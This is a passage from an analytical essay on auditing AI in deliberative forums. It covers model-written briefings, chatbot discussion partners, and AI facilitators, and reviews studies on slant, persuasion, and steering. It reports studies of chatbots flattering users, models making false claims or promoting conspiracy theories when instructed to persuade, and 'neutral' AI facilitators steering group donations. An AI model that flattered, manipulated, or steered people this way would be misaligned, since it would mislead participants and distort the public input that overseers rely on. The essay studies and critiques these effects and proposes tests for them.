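These experiments support the defenders only where the group includes people who have heard the other side. In a typical mini-public everyone reads the same briefing, so the whole event resembles the groups in which discussion did not help. Participants can make up for this if they bring rival frames from their own lives, as most adults can on abortion or taxes. But if the question is whether a chatbot should remember its users, many participants will first meet the arguments in the organisers' briefing.

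Discussion may also leave the effects of the survey's wording and format in place, since people talk about the proposals rather than the questionnaire. In the American results above, for disclosure, the gap between the two formats was 11.4 points before the weekend and 11.0 after it, though the gap for secrecy shrank from 10.5 points to 6.0.

A framing effect may disappear because people conform rather than because they reason their way out of it. In a group where half the members have read one article and half the other, conformity would also pull both halves towards the middle. The experiments show that mixed groups protect the result from a particular frame, which is valuable, but they do not show that each member was persuaded.

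### Briefings written by language models

An organiser who asks a language model to draft the briefing lets the model make many of these choices. To measure how models write about political issues, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench*, which combines such issues with thousands of writing requests taken from real users. They tested eight models from 2024 on 212 neutrally named issues. Every model took a consistent stance on at least 70% of the issues, though that stance could be neutral.

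In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 107 policy propositions before the Swedish election of September 2026. Six models wrote policy briefs, speeches, opinion pieces and other texts, and another model classified each text by how far it supported the proposition. OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced or neutral texts on 77 of the propositions and mostly one-sided supportive texts on only 2. At the other extreme, xAI's Grok wrote mostly one-sided supportive texts on 50. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposition.

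These figures depend on the wording of the requests as well as on the models. For example, Bruinsma and colleagues counted a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro" as neutral, although its wording encourages a supportive answer. The five models other than Grok supported two politically opposed proposals on gender recognition almost equally, averaging +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the existing Gender Recognition Act, on a scale from −2 to +2. This resembles the human bias towards agreeing. An organiser who asks a model to explain why chatbots should remember past conversations can therefore expect a case in favour, whatever the model's political leaning.

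Slant can also be hard to see in any single text. A caveat on one side may be defensible, and a reader notices the pattern only when she sees that the other side never gets one. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matched requests about subjects on opposite sides of politics, such as gun control and the right to bear arms. They used a language model to check the responses for differences in emphasis, caveats and attribution of blame. On a scale where 100% would mean symmetrical treatment, the leading models scored between 25% and 47%. The problem is at least partly fixable, since training a small model for symmetry raised its score from 21% to 62%.

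A briefing can also lean towards the centre. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models tended to drift towards centrist framing when they summarised news. A briefing with this framing would describe people who want no chatbot memory at all as having "some concerns about privacy".

### What expert vetting can and cannot repair

These experiments measured uncorrected model output. In a well-run forum, experts revise the draft, so a model's slant score doesn't measure the slant of the briefing that participants read. The experts may add a lot. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists revised an AI-drafted assessment. Most of the AI's sentences survived in some form, but the final text was longer and mostly new.

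Experts are likely to have more trouble noticing what the draft leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that a lawyer checking a legal document can look up a citation to see whether it is false, but has to redo the research to find a missing precedent, because nothing in the text points to it. People who check AI drafts often miss plain errors too. In an experiment cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted mistakes, and caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the errors.

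Having a second AI system check the briefing is not an adequate substitute. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI reviewers of clinical notes are particularly poor at noticing omissions. *MABPD* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents debate whether a news article is slanted. In a sample of 100 slanted articles the system missed, the main problem was omission in 46 and the choice of sources in 32.

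Before they see the draft, experts should list the arguments and facts they consider essential. They can then compare the draft with their list instead of judging whether it reads fairly.

### Testing other wordings and other briefings

The simplest test is to split the sample randomly in half and give each half a different wording of the same proposal. Organisers can do this in the first survey, which usually reaches far more people than the event. With 4,082 people, the number of Americans interviewed before Meta's forum, a difference of about 3 points between the halves would be distinguishable from chance. With the 393 who deliberated, the difference would have to be about 9 points. If each person gets the same wording again in the second survey, organisers can also see whether deliberation removes the effect. For example, if support is 70% under one wording and 55% under the other before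 the event, and 68% and 65% afterwards, the gap has shrunk from 15 points to 3, so the final result depends much less on the wording.

Briefings need a different design because group members talk to each other. Organisers can randomly assign some groups to read one briefing, some to read another, and some to be split, with half the members reading each. If groups that read one briefing reach different views from groups that read the other, the briefing has influenced the result. The split groups show what happens when people who read different versions talk to each other, as in Druckman and Nelson's experiment. Analysts should compare whole groups rather than individuals, so they will detect only large effects in a small forum.

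Opposing parties can each write a briefing, or each can write half of a shared one and confirm that it includes their strongest argument. The Tanzanian video on natural gas partly followed this approach, since politicians from three parties contributed to the script and approved it. The method works less well when the parties overlook the same thing. A chatbot company and a privacy group may disagree about deletion rights and both forget people who depend on a chatbot's memory because their own is failing. Two opposing briefings may also suggest that there are only two answers. Public Agenda's *Beyond Debate* proposed to test whether groups talk more productively when their materials set out a range of approaches instead of a two-sided debate.

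Whatever the design, organisers should publish the proposals, arguments and experts they considered and rejected, with reasons, along with any instructions they gave to a model and the model's first draft. Outsiders can then find omissions without repeating all the organisers' work. AI can help them look. *The Empty Chair* (2025) used a language model to raise missing perspectives in an assembly of 19 students. Organisers could add an AI's suggestions to the record, although it may miss the same things as the model that wrote the briefing.

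### The objection that no frame is neutral

Some critics will say that these tests set an impossible standard, because every question has to be worded somehow and every briefing has to leave something out. Hewitt and colleagues concede that briefing material cannot be chosen from a "view from nowhere". Bruinsma and colleagues cite work arguing that complete political neutrality in AI is neither feasible nor necessarily desirable.

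The critics are right about neutrality, but a result can be robust without neutral wording. Organisers can ask people on different sides to propose wordings they consider fair, test several of them, and report the highest and lowest level of support. A company that reports this range can no longer pick the wording that suits it. Someone still has to decide which wordings are reasonable, though, and the comparison won't reveal an omission that all the wordings share.

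The forum's own data allow a rough version of this check. After deliberation, majorities in all four countries wanted disclosure when people use chatbots in their relationships. The exact percentage varied between the separate statements and the either/or scale, but both showed a majority, so a rule requiring disclosure has a reasonable claim to public support. Support among Germans for relying on a user's national organisations, however, was 51% under one wording and 30.0% under another. If a company adopted that approach in Germany and cited only the 51%, it would be claiming a mandate that may have come from the wording.

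## Checking the AI as a source of information and a discussion partner

Everyone in a forum reads the same written briefing, so experts can vet it beforehand and outsiders can inspect it afterwards. A chatbot that answers participants' questions in effect writes a new briefing for each of them. For example, a participant who asks about hackers reads mostly about data breaches, while one who asks what chatbot memory is good for reads mostly about convenience. Experts can't approve these answers in advance, so organisers can only test how the chatbot behaves over many conversations. To do that, they need a standard for what influence is acceptable.

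### Deliberative Polls as the standard

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues propose that a chatbot should change people's opinions roughly as a Deliberative Poll on the same subject did. They took 65 proposals from four American polls with 2,460 participants in total. The polls were Meta's forum and the America in One Room polls of 2019, 2021 and 2022, the last of which was on elections.

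Each of the 4,088 people in the experiment used a 0 to 10 scale to rate the proposals on one of twelve topics, chatted by text with one of six models, and then rated the proposals again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Three quarters of the participants, chosen at random, discussed their topic, while the rest, the control group, chatted about travel. Having the control group chat too was sensible, because half of the topics concerned chatbots, and a pleasant chat about anything might change what someone thinks chatbots should be allowed to do.

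For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the chats with the average change in the poll. The two were positively associated for both the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and Meta's (p = 0.01), where p is the probability of an association at least this strong if there were really none. They found no evidence of an association in the travel group (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

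The chats did not bring people closer together, however, as the polls had.

| Change on the 0 to 10 scale | Deliberative Polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinions (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 on America in One Room proposals, +0.10 on Meta's |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 (could easily be chance) |

The six models had similar effects. Their effects differed significantly on only one of the twelve topics, targets for cutting emissions, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for running twelve tests. Hewitt and colleagues find the similarity reassuring, but only about 43 people discussed any one topic with any one model, so the experiment could have detected only large differences. Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the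 others on most measures. Since the models had similar effects despite these differences, such ratings seem a poor guide to how much a chatbot changes people's views.

### What agreement with the polls can show

Hewitt and colleagues conclude from the group that chatted about travel that the resemblance to the polls came from discussing the proposals. Their experiment does show that discussing the proposals changed opinions more than chatting about travel did. But finding a significant association in the discussion group and not in the travel group does not show that the associations differ, especially as the travel group was only a third of the size.

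Suppose, with invented numbers, that the association was 0.20 in the discussion group (standard error 0.08) and 0.10 in the travel group (standard error 0.14). The discussion group's result is significant (p = 0.01) and the travel group's is not (p = 0.48), much as in the real experiment. Yet the two associations differ by 0.10, with a standard error of √(0.08² + 0.14²) = 0.16, and chance would produce a difference that large more than half the time. A better test would subtract the travel group's change on each proposal from the discussion group's change and compare the result with the poll.

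Even if the resemblance is real, it shows only that views changed in a similar direction, not why they changed. A later essay from the team, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, acknowledges that a chatbot could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting one side of the story. It also explicitly assumes that the polls themselves worked mainly through information, reflection and discussion, which remains untested.

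A chatbot and a briefing may also share a bias. The experts who vet a briefing and the text a model learns from both draw on universities, official reports and large newspapers. If these sources neglect an argument, the poll and the chatbot will probably both neglect it, and they will agree. The models may even have learned from published reports of the polls, since the polls all took place before the models were released.

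Agreement between sources is hard to interpret. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people in Britain researched subjects such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. The two groups shifted by nearly the same amount, becoming more favourable to progressive statements and less favourable to conservative ones. This could mean either that the evidence favours progressive positions on these subjects, or that the web pages people find and the text models learn from lean the same way.

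*DeliberationBench* is therefore better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Kroner Dale and colleagues treat a correlation near or below zero as a cause for concern but do not regard a perfect correlation as the ideal, and they advise developers against training models to match the polls. A chatbot might supply a relevant fact that the poll's briefing missed. Hewitt and colleagues add that divergences that would benefit the model's maker deserve particular suspicion. If a company's chatbot made people much more favorable to chatbot memory than Meta's forum did, the company would need to explain the difference.

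The standard also goes out of date, and may do so even faster for questions about AI. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and several other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

### Flattery and the spread of opinions

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that opinions may have spread out because chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree with them too readily. A supporter and an opponent of a wealth tax would then each come away more convinced. The experiment did not test this explanation. The spread clearly grew between the two surveys, but the difference from the travel group could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

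A more direct test of sycophancy gave the opposite result. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make ten decisions each, from a set of thirty that ranged from investing money to supporting a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to their decision. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet the choices of people with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together among those who chatted than among those who did not. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% had expected the chats to push people apart.

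When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, it narrowed the gap less but did not widen it. They think the chats were informative enough to outweigh the flattery. Even a one-sided list of arguments can include one the person had not considered. However, many of their tasks were private economic decisions, and people may hold political opinions more firmly. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that people with extreme views may become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them.

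The difference between chats and polls may come more from the polls than from the chats. Members of a discussion group all hear the same people, which brings their views closer together through persuasion or conformity, while each chat goes differently. If conformity is part of the reason views became less spread out in the polls, a chatbot's failure to reproduce that part of the effect is not a flaw.

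A voice experiment from October 2026 separated the effects of flattery and argument. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers instructed the model to maintain one position or the other, or gave it no position. A control group recorded their own views without an AI. All 616 participants answered on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Compared with the control group, the answers of those who talked with the AI shifted as follows.

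| Instruction to the model | Shift in opinion | Conversations coded as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 | 87.4% |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | +0.38 | 86.9% |
| No position | −0.37 | 98.2% |

The last row matters most for organisers, who would normally give a chatbot no position. Participants' views still shifted, towards the side the model argued more effectively when instructed to take one. Frantzi and colleagues attribute this to a tendency the model acquired in training, but they concede that widely accepted arguments for the other side may be scarcer. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

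Sycophancy was not associated with how far people's opinions moved, but it was associated with feeling that the AI agreed with them, enjoying the conversation, and believing the AI had been persuasive. The evidence on opinion change is weak because fewer than one in ten conversations lacked sycophancy, leaving few for comparison. The margin of error is about half a point in either direction, which is more than the whole shift produced by the model without a position. Still, together with Conlon and Schwardmann's results, the finding suggests that organisers should worry more about which arguments a chatbot presents than about how warmly it presents them.

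### Why conversations with chatbots change minds

The largest experiments on this question used models instructed to persuade. No organiser should give a chatbot such instructions, but the experiments help show which features of a conversation change opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. Conversations moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word persuasive message did. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a percentage point, while asking the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points on a 100-point scale.

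Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) reached a similar result in *Just the Facts*. They had AI models talk with people who believed conspiracy theories, and removed one feature of the conversations at a time. The conversations reduced belief about as much when the AI's replies were half as long, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when they told the AI to inform rather than persuade. Only telling the AI to avoid facts and arguments substantially weakened the effect.

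These findings seem to favour the view that chatbots persuade people by giving reasons, but the claims they make need not be true. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from their 2025 conversations and rated 81% accurate. The conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since instructing a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

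A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People could hardly tell when the AI was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

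The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons: each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last is closer to deference than to persuasion. Participants can't weigh more than two new claims a minute while also writing replies, so they may conclude that anyone with so much to say is probably right.

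Among people whom the team surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on these opinions had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants in a Deliberative Poll take the final survey at the end of the event, when any chatbot's effect would be close to its peak.

Evidence is mixed on whether a warning makes participants more careful. In *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion on British policy issues. Policy disputes may leave more room for suspicion because fewer of them can be settled by a fact.

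### What participants learn

Chatbots seem to inform people. Luettgau and colleagues measured participants' belief in true and false statements before and after they researched two of four political topics. On the topics they researched, participants came to believe true statements more and false ones less. Chatbots and search engines worked equally well, though participants with chatbots finished 6–10% faster. In a US study, *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey also found that people learned more about crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT than with no resources, but about as much as with Google.

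In a second experiment, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic, and participants learned as much on average as they did from the ordinary version. But the persuasive version argued for a side chosen at random, so it may have pushed some people towards the truth and others away from it, with the two effects cancelling out.

A good quiz score also doesn't show that the information was balanced. A person can do very well on the quiz after learning ten true facts about chatbot memory, nine of them favourable.

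### Checks to run on a chatbot

Organisers should first check whether what the chatbot tells people is accurate. With participants' consent, they can save every conversation, extract the factual claims and check them. A model with web search can do most of this work. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, such a model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Organisers should report accuracy separately for each side of the issue, because an overall score would not reveal that a chatbot's claims were 95% accurate when they favoured a proposal but 70% accurate when they opposed it. They should not rely on participants' impressions instead, because people rarely notice false claims.

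An AI can mislead people with accurate claims by selecting which ones to present. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about, nearly all of them false. When the researchers also required truthful arguments, clearly false claims fell to 5.9% of all claims. Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.9 without the requirement.

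Organisers therefore also need to check the balance of arguments. They can count how often the chatbot raises each of the essential arguments that experts listed for the briefing. They should do this separately for participants who start out in favour and those who start out against. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot gives each supporter eight arguments for a proposal and five against, and each opponent the reverse. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, the totals balance, even though all participants have heard more arguments for their own side than against it.

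An organiser can begin this test before recruiting anyone. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning on each task, to 54 other models and compared the replies. An organiser could do the same with a supporter's question and an opponent's question about chatbot memory. The counts for each side don't have to be equal if the evidence favours one, but they should not depend on what the user already thinks.

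Organisers can test what participants learn from the chatbot by giving the same quiz to them and to others who spend equal time on the written briefing or a search engine. The quiz should include facts that are awkward for each side and ask people to state the best argument against their own view. If the chatbot users change their views more than the others but do no better on the quiz, greater understanding is unlikely to explain the extra change.

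The most revealing test is to instruct the same model to argue the other side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did this with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. The model raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The people it had misled rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than the other participants did. The truth had some advantage, since 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory and only 7% did when it argued for one. But the average changes depended mostly on the model's instructions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which reports a much smaller experiment, also found no sign that assistants were more persuasive when they argued for true claims.

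If a chatbot can move participants equally far for or against a proposal on chatbot memory, a shift in favour after an ordinary chat is weak evidence that the proposal is good. If it moves them further in one direction, the arguments on that side may be better, or the model may be better at making them. The transcripts can help distinguish these explanations. When Frantzi and colleagues' model argued that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the reasons of 92% of the people who agreed with it but only 24% of those who disagreed. When it argued the opposite position, it engaged with the reasons of 95% of those who agreed and 83% of those who disagreed. A model that answers objections to one position but evades objections to the other is not treating the two fairly, whatever their merits.

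A reversal test should use separate volunteers whose opinions will not count towards the result, and it should end with a correction. A correction can itself change people's views. In a study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a model first argued for a theory. A second conversation then refuted the false claims made in the first, and belief in the theory fell to about six points below its starting level.

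## Checking whether the facilitator moved the group

Unlike a chatbot that talks with participants one at a time, a facilitator can influence a whole group at once. A facilitator can do this without making an argument, by choosing whom to invite to speak, which remarks to repeat and when to move on. Suppose a group is divided over whether chatbots should remember past conversations, and the facilitator sums up by saying that most people seem comfortable with it as long as users can delete their history. Members who aren't comfortable now have to contradict the facilitator as well as other members. Researchers have measured this kind of influence in human facilitators, but their usual test doesn't work when one AI system runs every group.

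### Group leaders in São Tomé

São Tomé and Príncipe held a national forum on its economic priorities in which 148 groups discussed the same questions. The organisers drew the discussion leaders from public officials and civil society and assigned them to meetings at random. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) found that differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in many of the outcomes.

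Whether a third is a lot depends on how much variation chance would appear to explain. Suppose three facilitators each lead two groups, and support for a proposal ends up as follows.

| Facilitator | One group | Other group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 70% | 60% |

The overall average is 50%. The squared distances of the six results from 50 add up to 400 + 0 + 100 + 100 + 0 + 400 = 1,000. If we replace each result with its facilitator's average, the squared distances add up to 100 + 100 + 0 + 0 + 100 + 100 = 400. The facilitators therefore "explain" 400/1,000, or 40%, of the variation.

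Facilitators with no influence would produce that same share on average, even though it sounds like strong influence. Any two groups will differ somewhat, so averages of two groups will differ too. With *k* facilitators and *n* groups, the average share due to chance is (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), which here is 2/5.

A permutation test shows how unusual a result is. The analyst keeps the six results, pairs them in every possible way as if the facilitators had led different groups, and recalculates the share each time. Of the 15 possible pairings, 7 give a share of 40% or more, so the result in the table is not evidence of influence. Six groups are too few for this test, because even the pairing with the highest share, 90%, would come up by chance once in 15 times. If each facilitator led three groups, there would be 280 possible arrangements, and a strong effect could stand out.

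In São Tomé, Humphreys and colleagues analyzed between 30 and 40 leaders, so chance would explain roughly 20% to 27% of the variation. If their published figure of "over a third" does not already allow for this, the leaders' real influence was considerably smaller than that, though probably not zero. They also ran a test that does allow for chance, and after adjusting for location, they found that the leader made a significant difference on seven of twelve questions. If leaders had no real influence, chance would produce fewer than one such result on average. On a few questions, the leader's age or gender alone was associated with the outcome, which is hard to explain by the quality of the arguments.

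This analysis used group conclusions reported by the leaders, not participants' private answers. A leader could have changed people's minds, made them reluctant to disagree, or written down something the group had not concluded. An AI that writes up a discussion could also misreport its conclusions. When researchers surveyed individuals, average opinion changed significantly only on taxes, where the preferred rate fell from 16% to 11%. That suggests the leaders influenced the reports more than they influenced opinions. However, leaders with opposite views could have moved their groups in opposite directions, which would leave the national average unchanged. Humphreys and colleagues recommend that future experiments separate leading a discussion from reporting it.

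### Scripted moderators at Yale

Leaders in São Tomé differed in many ways besides their opinions. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, isolated the effect of a facilitator's stated view by writing it into a script. In 2007, 107 students in a Yale politics course met in 24 small groups to discuss the course's writing and exam requirements. They talked about each for 15 minutes and then voted by secret ballot, and the result was binding on the whole class. The students did not know they were in an experiment.

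Graduate students moderated the groups. Some were randomly assigned to read neutral statements, and others to make three short statements in favour of one option, at the start, middle and end of the discussion. The partial moderators also nodded or shook their heads as students spoke, but otherwise stayed out of the argument. Several complained afterwards that the script had paralysed them.

Under neutral moderators, 83% of students voted for three short papers over one short and one long paper. The figure was 97% when the moderator argued for three short papers and 62.5% when the moderator argued for the other option. On exams, support for the popular option fell from about 94% to 74% when the moderator argued for the unpopular one, a single cumulative final. Both drops of about 20 points are statistically clear. The 14-point increase is less certain, partly because so many students already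 wanted short papers.

Spada and Vreeland did not correct for the similarity of votes within groups because they had formed the groups at random. However, members of randomly formed groups can still influence each other. With an average of 4.5 students per group and a within-group correlation of 0.1, the two large effects would remain only narrowly significant.

The scripts contained reasons as well as endorsements. One reason was that three short papers require three different ideas, and coming up with ideas is the hardest part. A student who changed her vote because of this was persuaded by a fair point, but she was also steered, because her supposedly neutral moderator gave the best points for only one side. The experiment cannot show how many students responded to the argument and how many to the moderator's endorsement.

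Spada and Vreeland also compared individual moderators, as the São Tomé study did, and found no differences among their twelve. This comparison missed an influence large enough to decide a close vote because the bias was in the scripts, and the same moderator could read a biased script in one discussion and a neutral one in the next.

A speaking rule may have moved votes too. In randomly chosen groups, speaking time was strictly limited and no one could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. In the discussion of papers, support for the less popular option was about 17 points higher in these groups, regardless of the moderator's script. The effect did not appear in the discussion of exams, where very few students held the minority view. If the effect is real, the timed speaking queues on automated platforms are not neutral either, though one purpose of a queue is to give the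 minority a hearing.

### Why Tanzania's facilitators seem to have had little influence

The organisers of the Tanzanian poll on natural gas knew about the results from São Tomé and designed their event to avoid repeating them. Sandefur and colleagues had facilitators play a mostly passive role, encouraging people to speak without giving an opinion. Groups did not vote or try to agree, and participants gave their final answers individually in a confidential survey.

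Each facilitator led only one session per topic, so the São Tomé test was impossible. Sandefur and colleagues instead asked facilitators for their own views beforehand and checked whether participants ended up closer to those views. Any influence of this kind was small. Across all four topics, participants' later answers differed by 0.023 points for each one-point difference in the facilitator's view, with a margin of error of about 0.05 points either way.

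Sandefur and colleagues also checked for the other two kinds of facilitator influence in São Tomé. Independent note-takers recorded the tone of each discussion, which would show whether people had expressed views closer to the facilitator's than the ones they gave privately. Facilitators wrote their own summaries, which would show whether they misreported what their groups said. The researchers report that neither the notes nor the summaries were related to facilitators' views. However, their table of estimates contains one significant negative relationship, meaning that one set of reports leaned away from the facilitators' opinions.

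Tanzania's poll differed from São Tomé's forum in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show which protection worked. Like Tanzania's participants, the students in the Yale experiment voted in secret and did not have to agree, yet their moderators moved them by about 20 points. Tanzania's most important protection was therefore probably its passive facilitators. Timing may also have mattered. The Yale students voted immediately, while interviewers in Tanzania telephoned participants weeks later, when a brief influence could have worn off.

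An AI system that only manages the speaking queue is about as passive as the facilitators in Tanzania. One that summarises the discussion, asks follow-up questions and proposes compromises is much more active, even if it is instructed to be neutral.

### One AI facilitator in every group

Comparing facilitators requires at least two of them. If the same AI system runs all 50 groups in a forum and raises support by 15 points in each, the variation between facilitators is zero, just as it would be if the system had no effect.

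Humphreys and colleagues describe a simple model that makes the problem exact. Suppose that a share *α* of leaders favour a proposal, and that a leader who dislikes the result a group would otherwise reach can reverse it with probability *β*. If *p* is the share of all groups that end up adopting the proposal, the leaders' views explain this share of the variation:

*α*(1 − *α*)*β*² / *p*(1 − *p*)

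In one example, half the groups would adopt a proposal without their leaders' influence, and leaders can reverse an unwelcome result 60% of the time. If the leaders are evenly divided, half the groups still adopt the proposal, and the leaders' preferences account for 0.25 × 0.36 / 0.25 = 36% of the variation in results. If all the leaders favour the proposal, *α* is 1 and their preferences account for none of the variation, although they have raised adoption from 50% to 80%. The test cannot detect the leaders' influence in the second case, even though they are just as powerful as in the first. A forum with one AI facilitator is like the second case.

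Organisers therefore have to create the missing variation by running some groups without the AI, using models from several companies, or giving the same model opposing instructions in different groups. Suppose a forum on chatbot memory did all three and got these invented results.

| Facilitator | Support after discussion |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| The usual AI | 63% |
| Another company's AI | 62% |
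| The usual AI, told to favour the proposal | 70% |
| The usual AI, told to oppose it | 48% |

The usual AI raised support by 8 points compared with groups that ran themselves. This isn't necessarily steering, because the AI may have drawn out quiet members whose reasons convinced the others. The second model had almost the same effect, which rules out a quirk of the first model, though both could share a bias. The 22-point gap between the last two rows shows how much whoever writes the instructions can shift support. Organisers should run those two versions with separate volunteers, as in the reversal test for chatbots.

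Organisers can use groups led by human facilitators as the comparison instead of groups with no facilitator. Human facilitators will have some influence of their own, but if several of them each lead several groups, organisers can use the permutation test to measure the differences between facilitators.

These comparisons need many groups. With groups of ten and a within-group correlation of 0.1, an organiser needs about 19 groups with the AI and 19 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point effect like those at Yale. Detecting a 10-point effect takes about 75 of each. The American part of Meta's forum, with 393 participants, was large enough to detect a 20-point effect but not a 10-point one, though Meta did not compare groups with and without the AI.

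### AI facilitators and real donations

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used two of these remedies. In two experiments at Google DeepMind, groups of three strangers discussed by text, for at most five minutes, how to divide a donation among three charities drawn from a list of nine. Participants privately entered their preferred split before and after the discussion, and the results determined how the researchers distributed $7,200. The 879 participants were 846 different people, because some took part twice.

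One experiment, with 68 groups, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, all given the same brief instruction to help the group agree on a split. The other, with 225 groups, used only Gemini and compared a facilitator that summarised, one that looked for problems such as hasty agreement or a silent member, and no facilitator. Every group went through three rounds, with a different condition and different charities each time.

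The AI did not significantly improve agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 28.9 points in discussions without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the problem-spotter. Agreement had little room to rise further, because more than half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement. The experiments were also smaller than planned because participants dropped out. Parisi and colleagues had calculated that they needed 86 and 264 groups, and they recruited about enough people to fill them.

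The AI seemed to change what some groups agreed on. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points smaller with the problem-spotter than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points smaller with the summariser. An even split would give each charity about 33%, so the larger difference is about a sixth of that. Both facilitators had instructions to be neutral and not to introduce their own ideas.

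Parisi and colleagues looked for an explanation in the transcripts and concluded that the facilitators often repeated unusual proposals and made them look official. In one discussion from the first experiment, a participant put 40% on each of two animal charities and 20% on housing for orphans. Another split everything between the animal charities but was happy to change. Gemini restated the second idea as a 50/50 split with nothing for the orphans' charity, asked whether the group would be comfortable with it, and then asked members by name to confirm. All three agreed within half a minute.

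In another discussion, GPT-5 mini went further by opening with three ready-made splits, one labelled "urgent need", before any participant had made a proposal. One participant replied with only the letter of an option. Gemini also wrote about 82% of the words in the discussions it facilitated, and GPT-5 mini wrote about 85% in its own.

### How strong the evidence of steering is

Parisi and colleagues call their analyses of steering exploratory, because they designed the experiments to measure agreement. They report that the shifts for the Global Fund for Women would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001), and this result would survive a correction for testing nine charities under two facilitators. A bigger problem is that members of a group usually finished with nearly the same split, so three answers contain little more information than one. Each charity came up in only about 75 discussions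 per condition. If the test counted each person's answer separately, the evidence is considerably weaker than the reported p-value implies.

The comparison also uses only the final splits. Groups in one condition may have liked the Global Fund for Women less to begin with, or may have discussed it alongside more popular charities. Subtracting each group's average split before the discussion from its final one would remove much of this noise.

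The evidence for the mechanism is only suggestive. Parisi and colleagues observed larger shifts for charities that people without a facilitator disagreed about more, as expected if the AI were promoting unusual proposals. But averages are also less precise where people disagree more, so chance would produce the same pattern. A researcher could test the mechanism directly by randomly choosing in which groups the AI may restate participants' numbers.

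The task made groups unusually easy to steer. Participants knew that groups with more agreement would have more weight in the final distribution, so they had a reason to accept any reasonable split the facilitator presented. Members of a citizens' assembly may feel a similar pressure, but participants in a Deliberative Poll should not. Five minutes is also too short for most people to question a summary. No group had a human facilitator, so the experiments cannot show whether a person summarising the same discussions would have moved groups as far.

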